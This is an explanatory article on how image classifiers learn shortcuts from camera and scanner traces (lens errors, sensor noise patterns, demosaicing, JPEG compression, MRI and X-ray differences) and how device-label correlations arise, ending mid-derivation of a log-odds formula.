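# Why image classifiers fail when the camera or scanner changes

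## How image classifiers are trained and tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several categories, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Many classifiers become less accurate when the pictures come from a different camera or scanner, and one reason is that they have learned to recognise the equipment. In *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to tell apart two manufacturers' shampoo bottles, which differ only in small details of a printed batch code. In one version of the training set, the pictures of each manufacturer's bottles came from a different pair of phones, and the networks learned to recognise which phone took each picture. When tested on a set with equal numbers of pictures of each manufacturer's bottles from every phone, one common network was right 50.5% of the time, about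 the same as random guessing.

### What training does

To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three per pixel. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 150,528 numbers. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable constants called parameters, often millions of them. The network turns the grid into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is its answer. In the process it computes features, which are quantities that respond to particular patterns in the image, such as an edge, a texture or the spacing of dots in a batch code. Engineers used to design features by hand, but a modern network learns its own from examples, and these can include patterns that a person would not notice.

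Some of those patterns belong to the object. A core feature is a property of the object that is relevant to the correct answer whichever device took the image, such as the print on the bottle. Other patterns come from the acquisition pipeline, which is everything between the scene and the stored file, including the lens, compression and resizing. A device trace is a pattern in the pixels that reveals which equipment or processing produced the image.

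Training needs a collection of images x₁, …, xₙ with their correct answers, or labels, y₁, …, yₙ. It also needs a loss function L, which measures how wrong the network's output f(x) is for one image. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Networks usually train on a smoother version, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30. What a developer would like to make small is the risk, the expected loss over all the images that the classifier will meet:

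R(f) = E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

Nobody can compute that average, since most of those images do not exist yet. Training therefore minimises the average loss over the images at hand, the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ)) ]

Training adjusts the classifier's parameters in small steps until the average loss over all the training images is as low as it will go. This is called empirical risk minimisation, which *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces to Vladimir Vapnik's work of 1991.

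The formula includes the image and the label but not the device. In the bottle set where phone and manufacturer always go together, a rule based on the print and a rule based on the phone both bring the empirical risk to zero. Ye and colleagues point out that the optimisation does not account for such a side attribute, so a network can use it to make predictions. The link between phone and manufacturer is a spurious correlation, meaning that it helps prediction in the training data but does not hold where the model will be used. A decision rule that works on the training distribution by using such a link is called a shortcut.

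### Why a held-out test set cannot expose a shortcut

A low training loss is weak evidence that a network will classify new images correctly, because a large network can memorise its training images. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual safeguard. Developers split their data, commonly at random, into a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a hold-out test set that they use only at the end. A network that has only memorised its training images will do badly on the test set, so this method detects memorisation well.

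A random split does not reveal a shortcut, because the test images share the accidental patterns of the training images. If a laboratory has 1,000 bottle photographs, 500 per manufacturer, and used a different phone for each manufacturer, then a random test set of 100 will have the same pairing of phone and manufacturer as the other 900. A rule that looks only at the phone will get all 100 right. If the pairing held for only 95% of the collection, the rule would get about 95 right, which would still look like a good result. A larger random test set would only measure the same misleading accuracy more precisely.

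*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures laid out the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when shape and position were no longer linked. At least three rules fit the original pictures: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or look at the position. Because all three rules also work on a test set from the same source, only pictures that differ systematically from the training data can show which one the network learned.

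A hospital may also be slow to notice that a deployed classifier's accuracy has fallen. New clinical images arrive without correct answers, as Castro and colleagues note, so the hospital may have no direct way to measure accuracy.

### AUC, and internal and external tests

Accuracy, the most familiar score, is the share of images that a classifier gets right. It depends heavily on how common each category is. If 5% of scans show a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) lists accuracy among the most frequently used scores in medical image analysis and warns that it can change substantially when disease frequency differs between the study and the clinic.

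Medical studies therefore often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, suppose a model gives two scans with the disease scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three scans without it scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one positive and one negative, the positive scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ordering is 1.0. Duplicating every healthy scan would not change the AUC, because the numbers of right and wrong pairs would both double. However, a model can get a high AUC by using a shortcut. In the bottle set with perfect pairing, a model that only recognises the phone has an AUC of 1.0 on held-out pictures.

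The source of the test images matters more than the choice of score. An internal test uses held-out images from the training sources, while an external test uses images from other sources, such as another hospital, dataset or set of phones. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) made an early comparison of the two by training a car classifier on each of six photograph collections and testing it on all six. The score was average precision, which is high when the top-ranked pictures contain cars. Its mean was 53.4% on the collection a classifier was trained on and 27.5% on the other five. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 had the highest internal score, 96.9%, but averaged only 26.7% on the other collections.

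External scores need careful interpretation. When the task was to find people, classifiers trained on the PASCAL VOC collection scored higher on the other collections than on their own (27.1% against 20.7%), probably because some of the others were easier. An external test can also miss a shortcut. If a second laboratory photographed the bottles with the same phones in the same pairing, the phone-recogniser would pass there too. When a score does drop, the cause can't be identified from the drop alone.

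### Kinds of distribution shift

The causes are easier to separate with some notation. Write P(x, y) for the joint distribution of images and labels, that is, how often each combination of image and label turns up. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between training and use. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, adopted the definition, under the name "dataset shift", to bring order to a field where authors used many names for the same thing. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

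P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

Here P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the image, and P(x|y) describes what images with a given label look like. The standard types of shift change one factor and hold another fixed:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. A new phone takes darker pictures, in which the batch code identifies the manufacturer as well as before.
- Label shift, also called prior probability shift or prevalence shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. The same phones now photograph nine of one manufacturer's bottles for each of the other's, where the training set had equal numbers.
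- Concept shift, a changed relation between image and label: P(y|x) changes. The phones swap manufacturers, so a picture too blurred to read, whose only clue is the phone's trace, now probably shows the other manufacturer's bottle.

The blur in the last example matters because perfectly legible print would identify the manufacturer both before and after the swap, so P(y|x) need not change. The swap would still change the probability of the label given the device trace alone, which is the only part of the image that the shortcut uses.

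A change of equipment can fit more than one of these categories. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) classifies a change of scanner as covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists scanners under both covariate shift and "conditional shift", where P(x|y) changes because the same disease looks different on another machine. Castro and colleagues name the shift by its cause, calling it acquisition shift. Their example is a model trained on images from a 3-tesla research MRI scanner and then used on ordinary 1.5-tesla machines.

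None of these names describes whether device and label were correlated in the training set. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) treats properties such as the hospital of origin as attributes alongside the label. If y is the label and d is the device, then P(y, d) = P(y|d) · P(d), and either factor can change. A correlation shift is a change in P(y|d), the relationship between devices and labels. An unfamiliar-device shift is a change in P(d) such that images arrive from equipment that was absent or rare in training. Swapping the phones between manufacturers causes only a correlation shift, while buying a new model of phone for all the bottles introduces an unfamiliar device. Real moves from one hospital to another can involve both shifts.

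### Datasets with recognisable habits

An image's source can affect a classifier only if images from different sources are distinguishable. Torralba and Efros tested this in a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular collections and trained a simple classifier, using hand-designed features, to name the collection each image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, and accuracy was still rising as they added training images. The classifier still beat chance when they cropped images from five collections to show only cars, with 61% accuracy compared with 20% for guessing.

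Much of the difference between datasets was in content and composition. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars. Torralba and Efros also suspected "capture bias", photographers' tendency to picture objects in similar ways. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) includes the effect of the capture device in capture bias.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the original game thirteen years later with modern networks and far larger collections designed to be broad. After training on a million images from each of three internet collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp), a network correctly named the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With six collections it scored 69.2%, compared with about 17% for guessing. On the three-way task, a network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%, while twenty machine-learning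 researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He trained a network to tell apart three random subsets of a single collection. It did no better than chance on new images, so the high scores reflect real differences between the collections.

Researchers disagree about which differences the networks use. Liu and He added noise, blur or colour changes to all the images, or shrank them, and accuracy mostly stayed above 75%. They concluded that the networks use more than low-level marks such as compression artefacts. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that those alterations don't account for an important mark. The collections differ in their typical image size, and resizing every picture to a common size leaves patterns that depend on the original size. When they first reduced each image to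 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 × 224, accuracy on the same three collections fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. They also gave their networks 1,000 artificial textures with no content, at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp.

The texture result is hard to explain unless the networks rely partly on image size. The resizing result is more ambiguous, because passing images through 112 × 112 pixels also destroys fine detail in the scene, and the remaining accuracy is still about twice chance. Liu and He got 78.4% accuracy at the even coarser 64 × 64, but they used a hundred times as many training images per collection, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The networks probably use both image content and processing traces, but neither paper establishes how much they rely on each.

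## The marks that equipment leaves in an image

A training photograph of one of the shampoo bottles passes through a lens, a sensor, the phone's software and a compression program before anyone resizes it. Each of these leaves a trace in the image, and resizing can add another.

### The lens

The lens focuses light from the bottle onto the sensor, with small errors. Less light reaches the corners than the centre (vignetting). Magnification also varies across the picture, so the straight edge of a label can come out slightly curved (radial distortion). Because glass bends each colour by a different amount, the red, green and blue parts of the picture don't quite line up (chromatic aberration), which leaves coloured fringes where dark print meets a white label. All three errors depend on the design of the lens, so phones of the same model tend to share them.

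Cameras correct some of these errors, but the corrections can leave marks as well. According to *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a review of how phone cameras work, manufacturers measure the vignetting in the factory, and the phone brightens the outer parts of each picture to correct it. Brightening a pixel also amplifies its noise, so the corners are noisier than the centre. The camera corrects radial distortion by warping the picture. Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, points out that this moves the picture relative to the sensor's pixels by an amount that depends on the zoom.

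### The sensor

The sensor is a grid of light detectors, usually one per pixel, that cannot distinguish colours on their own. Manufacturers therefore cover the detectors with coloured filters. In the common Bayer pattern, each square of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue. The filters' tint varies with sensor make and model, so two phones with different sensors record different raw numbers for the same red bottle cap.

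The recorded numbers also contain random noise. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists three sources: shot noise from the physics of light detection, thermal noise in the pixels, and read noise from the circuit that reads them out. Shot noise arises because light comes in separate photons, and it is relatively larger in dim pictures. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by about √N, which is 1% for 10,000 photons but 10% for 100.

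The photographer, or the phone's automatic exposure, affects the noise through three settings. A high ISO, which raises the sensor's sensitivity, brightens the picture but can add noise. A slow shutter lets in more light but blurs moving objects, and a wide aperture lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues displayed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and photographed them under many combinations of these settings, with the room lights on and off. Some of the 202,000 resulting pictures had lost essential features of the object, so the same device can evidently produce very different images.

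Other irregularities stay the same from one picture to the next. Pixels differ slightly in size, and the silicon is not perfectly uniform, so some pixels always respond a little more strongly than others. The standard model in camera forensics, the field that traces pictures to their sources, is:

I = I₀ + I₀K + noise

Here I₀ is the picture that a perfect sensor would record, and K is a grid with one fixed number for each pixel. The two are multiplied pixel by pixel. A pixel with K = 0.01 always reads 1% too high, giving 101 where the true brightness is 100 and 202 where it is 200. In a completely black area I₀K is zero, so the pattern disappears. This pattern is called photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU.

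Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, uses a fuller version, which in the same notation is:

I = I₀ + I₀K + τD + c + Θ

The grid D describes how much charge each pixel gathers in darkness. A pixel with a very large D shows up as a bright dot, or "hot pixel". The factor τ grows with temperature, exposure time and ISO. The grid c holds fixed offsets, and Θ is the remaining noise, most of it random. At exposures of 1/60 second or less, τD is usually very weak, so the shorter model is good enough for most purposes.

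The fixed pattern is also far too weak to see. For a uniform grey picture with a brightness of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, Fridrich gives the average square of I₀K as 0.5. A typical deviation is therefore about 0.7 of a brightness level, or roughly half a percent of the picture's brightness.

### How the fixed pattern identifies a camera

The pattern is weak, but it can identify an individual camera. Lukás, Fridrich and Goljan set out the basic method in *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise* (2006), and later researchers refined it.

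An analyst first estimates K from several pictures that the camera is known to have taken. A denoising filter F produces a smoothed copy of each picture, and subtracting the copy leaves a noise residual, W = I − F(I). The residual contains I₀K along with random noise and some leftover edges and textures from the scene. The analyst then combines the residuals, pixel by pixel:

K̂ = (W₁I₁ + … + W_dI_d) / (I₁² + … + I_d²)

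The random noise tends to cancel across the d pictures, while the pattern K is the same in all of them. Bright pictures get more weight in the estimate because the pattern is stronger in them. Fridrich reports that as few as 20 ordinary photographs, or about half as many pictures of the sky, can give a good estimate of K.

To test a new picture, the analyst computes its residual W and measures the correlation between W and K̂I. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 for unrelated patterns, but even a correct match has a low correlation. In *SPN-CNN*, Kirchner and Johnson (2019) cut pictures from ten mobile devices into squares of 400 × 400 pixels and compared each square with the matching part of its own camera's pattern. With the standard filter, the median correlation was between 0.024 and 0.071, depending on the device.

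Such low correlations can still be convincing because there are so many pixels. If two patterns of n independent pixels are unrelated, their correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. For a 400 × 400 square this is 0.0025, so a correlation of 0.05 is twenty times the typical chance value. For a 50 × 50 square the chance value is 0.02, so the same correlation is only 2.5 times as large and could be an accident. Kirchner and Johnson found that identification became less reliable at 100 × 100 and 50 × 50 pixels.

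The method is very accurate on full-size pictures. In a test that both Fridrich and Kirchner describe, researchers applied it to more than a million photographs from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. It matched 97.6% of the photographs to the right camera, with a false-match rate of about 1 in 42,000. Newer phones can be harder to identify because many take several exposures, align them and merge them into one picture, so a pixel may no longer correspond to a single point on the sensor. Kirchner notes that identification may fail on such pictures unless the analyst realigns them region by region.

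### On-board processing

The sensor records only one colour at each pixel, and a chip called the image signal processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. This step is called demosaicing. In the simplest version, the green value at a pixel under a red filter is the average of its four green neighbours, so neighbouring values of 100, 104, 98 and 102 give 101. Two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are estimates. The filter mosaic repeats every two pixels, so the relation between measured and estimated values does too.

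Manufacturers use their own, more elaborate formulas, and the differences are detectable. Chen and Stamm, in *Robust camera model identification using demosaicing residual features*, built a classifier that measures these relations between neighbouring colour values. It identified the right model for 98.14% of pictures from 68 camera models, compared with about 1.5% for random guessing. It also remained accurate after further JPEG compression.

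The next steps change how the whole picture looks. White balance estimates the colour of the lighting and divides it out, so a white label looks white under a yellow lamp. If two phones estimate the lamp differently, one picture will be warmer than the other. A colour table then adjusts particular shades, and a tone curve fits the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels into the output's 256 or 1,024, often adding contrast. *Mobile Computational Photography* notes that manufacturers may sell the same camera with different colour settings in different regions, with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America.

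The phone also removes noise, usually by averaging similar or neighbouring pixels. This makes any remaining noise smoother and may blur fine print. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) also lists sharpening among the usual steps. Sharpening exaggerates fine contrast and can leave a thin bright or dark halo along an edge.

The order and strength of these operations vary. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) notes that cameras produce different colours from the same scene, depending on their model and settings. Two manufacturers can buy the same processing chip and tune it differently, so knowing the hardware isn't enough to predict the marks it leaves in an image.

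### JPEG compression and resizing

Most cameras save pictures as JPEG files, which take less space because they discard detail. The compressor divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 numbers called coefficients. One coefficient gives the block's average brightness, and the others give the strength of progressively finer ripples in brightness. The compressor divides each coefficient by a step size from a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number. Larger steps give smaller files but lose more detail. Different camera manufacturers and programs use different tables.

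If a JPEG table has a step of 10 for a coefficient of 43, saving the file rounds 43/10 = 4.3 to 4, and opening it gives back 4 × 10 = 40. With a step of 12, 43/12 ≈ 3.58 also rounds to 4, but opening the file gives 4 × 12 = 48. The same detail is therefore weaker than the original in one picture and stronger in the other. Across a whole picture, this coefficient can only be a multiple of 10 with the first table and a multiple of 12 with the second. JPEG also rounds each block separately, which can leave faint seams every eight pixels.

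Saving a picture twice leaves a further trace, which *On the exploitation of DCT statistics for cropping detectors* (2024) describes as one of the first things forensic analysts look for. Suppose the phone uses a step of 12 and an editing program then saves the picture again with a step of 10. The multiples of 12 are rounded to multiples of 10, so 12 goes to 10, 24 to 20, 36 to 40 and 48 to 50, but nothing goes to 30 or 90. In real pictures these gaps are only dips, because the program rounds the pixels before it compresses them again, but saving a picture once with a step of 10 would not produce them. A much larger second step hides the dips, and *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016) warns that strong later compression ruins the traces of earlier compression.

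Resizing leaves its own regular pattern. If a program doubles the width of a picture by simple interpolation, every second pixel in a row is the average of the pixels on either side. Other enlargements space the pattern differently, so the spacing can be used to work out a resized picture's original size.

### Device, model and setting

Of these traces, the fixed pixel pattern and the positions of hot pixels are specific to an individual device. Even two cameras of the same model have statistically independent patterns. Lens errors and demosaicing formulas are usually shared by all cameras of a model, and sometimes by several models from one manufacturer. Noise level, white balance and JPEG step sizes depend largely on settings, so they can differ between two pictures from the same phone and match in pictures from different phones.

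Forensic analysts have to separate the marks of an individual camera from those it shares with other cameras. An estimate of K, the camera's fingerprint, also picks up whatever else appears in every picture, including regular patterns from demosaicing and JPEG compression. Fridrich calls these "non-unique artifacts", and they can make two cameras of one model look like the same camera. She removes them by subtracting the average of each row and column, separately for each position in the color filter mosaic, and then filtering out other regular patterns. The removed patterns can be used to identify the camera's model or brand.

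If a classifier has learned to use a phone model's colours as a shortcut, the shortcut will still work on a new phone of that model, but one based on a single phone's fixed pixel pattern would stop working as soon as someone replaced that phone with another of the same model.

### What survives on the way to a small input

Neural networks rarely receive the file as the camera saved it. Developers often shrink photographs to something like 224 × 224 pixels, or cut out pieces of that size, and may compress them again. The effect on a trace depends mainly on how many pixels it spans:

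| Trace | What it can reveal | Cropping | Shrinking to 224 × 224 | Recompression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | Individual device | Survives, but shifted | Mostly averages out | Survives if moderate |
| Demosaicing pattern | Camera model | Survives | Mostly averages out | Often survives |
| Fine noise | ISO and denoising | Survives | Mostly averages out | Weakens |
| JPEG steps and block edges | Compression setting | Survive, but shifted | Mostly average out | Weaken, especially if it is strong |
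| Vignetting and distortion | Lens and zoom | Depends on the part kept | Survive | Survive |
| Colour and tone | Model and settings | Survive | Survive | Mostly survive |

Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 × 3,000 pixels to 224 × 224 leaves one pixel for about every 239 in the original. If the program averages those 239, variations that are independent from pixel to pixel become weaker by a factor of √239, or about 15. The fixed pattern's typical deviation of 0.7 brightness levels falls to about 0.05, far below the whole-number steps in which the file stores brightness. An 8 × 8 JPEG block becomes smaller than a single pixel, but a colour cast or a dark corner remains about as strong as before. Some programs skip pixels instead of averaging them, which preserves more of the fine variation.

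Milder shrinking does much less damage. Fridrich tested 720 photographs that one camera took over four years. A program cropped each by up to half in both dimensions, shrank it to between 50% and 100% of its size, and saved it as a JPEG at quality 85. The identification method missed only two of them and rejected all 915 pictures from other cameras.

We can infer little from this result about whether an ordinary classifier would use the fixed pattern. Fridrich's program already had an estimate of K, and for each picture it tried up to about 200 sizes and every possible position until the two lined up. A classifier has to learn the pattern from its training images, which developers commonly crop and flip at random, moving the pattern to different places. Traces that look alike all over the picture, such as colour, noise texture or the demosaicing pattern, should be much easier to learn. Jackson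 and colleagues ran further tests to identify which trace their bottle networks had used, and other researchers have recovered camera data from the outputs of large pretrained networks.

Cropping at full resolution has the opposite effect from shrinking. A 224 × 224 crop keeps the fine traces but loses most of the gradual change in brightness from centre to corner. Neither shrinking nor cropping is therefore a general way to remove device traces.

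### A network that learned to read the lens

Colour fringes were an early example of a device trace that a network used without anyone intending it to. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) wanted to train a network to recognise objects without human labels. They used self-supervised learning, in which the answers to the training task come from the images themselves. Their program cut two square patches from a photograph, and the network had to predict which of eight positions the second patch occupied relative to the first, such as above or to the left. This should require some knowledge of the objects shown, such as where a cat's ear sits relative to its face.

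The researchers expected the network to use easier clues, such as a line or texture that continued from one patch into the other. To prevent this, they left a gap of about half a patch between the two and moved each patch by up to seven pixels at random. Even with these precautions, some patches that the network treated as similar had nothing in common except their location in the photograph.

The cause was chromatic aberration. In some cameras the lens shrinks one colour, commonly green, towards the centre of the picture relative to the others. The network can use the direction and size of the resulting fringe to tell where on the lens each patch came from, and so work out the relative position of two patches without recognising anything in them. The fringes were still detectable after each photograph had been shrunk to between 150,000 and 450,000 pixels, before the program cut out patches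 of 96 × 96.

To confirm the explanation, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict the absolute position of a single patch. It was not very accurate overall, but on the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

They tried two ways of removing the clue. One, "projection", removes the difference between green and magenta (red plus blue) from every pixel. With a = [−1, 2, −1] as the green-magenta direction, it multiplies each pixel's colour by:

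B = Id − aᵀa / (aaᵀ)

where Id is the identity matrix, which leaves a colour unchanged. For a greenish pixel with red, green and blue values of (100, 130, 100), the product with a is −100 + 260 − 100 = 60. Dividing by aaᵀ = 6 gives 10, and subtracting 10a leaves (110, 110, 110), a neutral grey. The other treatment, "colour dropping", keeps one randomly chosen colour channel of each patch and replaces the other two with faint random noise. The two worked about equally well.

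Projection raised the position network's error on the best tenth of images from 0.255 to 0.321. That is still better than guessing the centre, but the remaining advantage may not come from the lens. Sky is usually near the top of a photograph, which could help the network predict position, and choosing the best tenth of images favours lucky predictions. Projection also discards real colour information about the object.

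The trace was useful here even without a link between cameras and labels, because it revealed a patch's position, which was what the network had to predict. The bottle networks needed such a link because a phone's trace doesn't reveal who made the shampoo.

### Medical scanners

Medical images carry similar marks. The elements of a digital X-ray detector differ in sensitivity, as camera pixels do, and calibration corrects most of the difference. The manufacturer's software then adjusts contrast and sharpens edges, so one machine may show the same chest with sharper ribs or darker lungs than another.

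In pathology, a slide scanner photographs a thin slice of stained tissue through a microscope. The scanner's lamp, sensor and colour processing affect the shade of pink or purple in the file, and so does the laboratory's staining. Researchers can separate the scanner's effect from the staining's only by scanning the same slide on several machines. The files are often far too large for a network to process whole, so developers commonly cut them into small patches instead of shrinking them. As a result, fine traces of the sensor and of compression can reach the network.

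An MRI scanner places the patient in a strong magnetic field and measures radio signals from the body. A 3-tesla machine generally gives a stronger signal relative to noise than a 1.5-tesla machine, and the contrast between tissues also differs. The protocol, which includes the timing of the radio pulses, the slice thickness and other settings the operator chooses, can change the image as much as the hardware does. Ordinary MRI brightness has no standard unit, so a value of 300 on one scanner may correspond to 900 on another. Developers can easily rescale these values, but differences in tissue contrast are harder to remove because they also change how a tumour looks against the tissue around it.

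## How equipment comes to predict the label

A scanner's marks help to predict a disease only if the disease is more common in images from some scanners than in images from others. This is a device-label correlation, which means that the probability of a label y in a given dataset, P(y|d), varies with the device d. If 90% of the pictures from one phone show one manufacturer's bottles, and 90% of those from another phone show a second manufacturer's, anyone who recognises the phone can guess the bottle's manufacturer correctly nine times out of ten.

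A correlation between device and label in a dataset is spurious for a particular use of the classifier when it results from how the data were collected and need not hold in that use. The same correlation can therefore be spurious for one hospital and reliable for another.

Statisticians often use "spurious" for a correlation without causation, and Ye and colleagues begin with that meaning. They add that machine-learning researchers use the word because such correlations tend to change when the data distribution shifts. This section uses the second meaning. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, mention photos of birds at a particular focal length as a possible spurious correlation. The link probably has a causal explanation, since wild birds are small and far away and photographers choose long lenses to photograph them. It would still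 mislead a classifier given phone pictures of a garden feeder.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the same idea by calling a feature stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every environment, and unstable if it varies. A correlation shift therefore makes a device trace unstable.

### The causal graph

Castro and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram of the assumed causes in a dataset. An arrow from A to B means that setting A to a different value, with everything else held fixed, would change the likelihood of B.

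The usual diagram of a device-label correlation starts with something that affects both the device and the label, such as the hospital. One arrow runs from the hospital to the label, because some hospitals treat sicker patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), for example, reports that pneumonia was far more common in one hospital system's X-rays than in the others'. Another arrow runs from the hospital to the device, because each hospital buys its own machines. The label affects the core feature (pneumonia clouds the lung), the device leaves its own trace, and both end up in the pixels.

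The device and the label are correlated even though the diagram has no arrow between them. Two variables can be correlated through a path whichever way its arrows point, unless two of the arrows point into the same variable. The path from trace to device to hospital to label has no such variable, so the trace carries information about the label. Holding the hospital fixed blocks this path, so if the hospital is the only shared cause of device and label, the correlation disappears among images from any single hospital.

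Urgency, the date or the photographer can also link equipment to the label, as the hospital can. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports that the odds of fracture were equal on the two main scanners once the researchers had matched patients with and without fractures on age, symptoms and other personal details. This would be expected if staff had been sending different kinds of patient to different machines.

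Sometimes the labeled condition affects which device takes the image. Pneumonia can make a patient too ill to walk to the X-ray room, so staff bring a portable machine to the bed. The correlation between pneumonia and portable machines therefore remains even when all the images come from one hospital.

Discarding images can also create a correlation where none existed. Suppose a team has 400 scans, 100 for each combination of old or new scanner and diseased or healthy patient. It discards the healthy scans from the old scanner because they are blurry, but keeps the diseased ones because they are scarce. All 100 remaining scans from the old scanner show disease, compared with half of the 200 from the new one. In the diagram, the arrows from device and label both point to "kept in the dataset", and looking only at the kept images creates a correlation between device and label. Castro and colleagues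 warn of this whenever selection depends on both the image and the label.

### Acquisition shift

Castro and colleagues add a variable for the patient's true anatomy, Z, which is not directly observed. The image X is an imperfect measurement of Z. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), where the same anatomy produces a different image because the scanner, resolution or protocol has changed. It is separate from a change in the patients' anatomy, P(Z), or in how common the disease is, P(Y).

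Equipment can predict the label only if the devices differ in which patients they are used to scan, as well as in the images they produce. If a hospital scanned the same patients on two machines, the images would differ but the proportion with cancer would not. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a model for detecting prostate cancer moves from a research MRI scanner to ordinary clinics, and the research patients are mostly younger men. They warn that when both differences are present, a model may learn to use image quality to predict cancer.

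A model can learn to associate blur with cancer only if its training images include both sharp and blurry scans. Suppose a team pools 1,000 sharp research scans, of which 10% show cancer, with 1,000 blurrier scans from a clinic with older patients, of which 30% do. In the pooled data, the blurrier scans are three times as likely to show cancer. If the clinic then buys a research-grade scanner, its patients' images will look like those of the low-risk group, and the model will underestimate their risk.

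### Four routes to the correlation

Collecting each class separately is the most direct way to make equipment predict the label. The shampoo-bottle problem began this way. Jackson and colleagues explain that in the original industrial dataset, the two manufacturers' bottles had been photographed with entirely different sets of cameras. For their experiments, they collected 3,090 new images. Four people each photographed equal numbers of both manufacturers' bottles with each of five phones, in one room under controlled lighting. The researchers could then create a correlation between phone and manufacturer by leaving out certain combinations of the two.

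Medical researchers have also combined classes from separate sources, especially when they needed data quickly. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study of COVID-19 patients in Lombardy, criticises earlier COVID-19 papers for this. Most of those papers took their X-rays of people without the disease from a public collection of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. Comparing these children with adult COVID-19 patients mixes the effects of the disease with differences in imaging systems and protocols, which may have inflated the reported accuracy. It also mixes the effects of the disease with those of age, so a high score wouldn't show that a classifier had used the scanner.

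Hospitals create the correlation when they routinely send sicker patients to particular machines. Differences in referral rules between regions can also create it. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. A model trained in the ordinary way would pick up the scanner artefacts of each location. This case is harder to fix than the bottles because the disease also looks different at each stage.

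Replacing equipment during a study has a similar effect if the mix of labels changes at about the same time. A hospital might scan its healthy volunteers first, replace the scanner, and then scan the patients. The evidence for this route is less direct. Badgeley and colleagues predicted the year of hip X-rays from the images, accounting for 39% of the variation (R² = 0.39). The X-rays covered 2008 to 2016 and came from 12 machines. Something in the images evidently changed over time, but the result doesn't establish that the equipment caused the change or that the year helped to predict fractures.

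Finally, equipment can predict the label even with ordinary collection procedures, because some subjects call for certain lenses and settings. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, measured such links between subject and equipment in very large collections of web images. The lens can even affect the label. *Amodal Completion and Size Constancy in Natural Scenes* (2015), which describes a program that estimates focal length from the type of scene, notes that a photo of a church pulpit taken with a short focal length shows the whole church, so nobody tags it as a pulpit.

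### The best classifier for the training data

It may seem that a classifier using such a link has made a mistake. To see whether it has, let Y be the label (1 or 0), S a core feature and C the device trace. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the label once both are known:

P(Y=1|S,C) / P(Y=0|S,C) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] · [P(S,C|Y=1) / P(S,C|Y=0)]

Now assume that S and C are independent given the label: among images with the same label, knowing the device tells you nothing about the core feature. Then P(S,C|Y) = P(S|Y) · P(C|Y), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

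log-odds of Y=1 = log[P(Y=1)/P(Y=0)] + log[P(S|Y=1)/P(S|Y=0)] + log[P(C|Y=1)/P(C|Y=0)]

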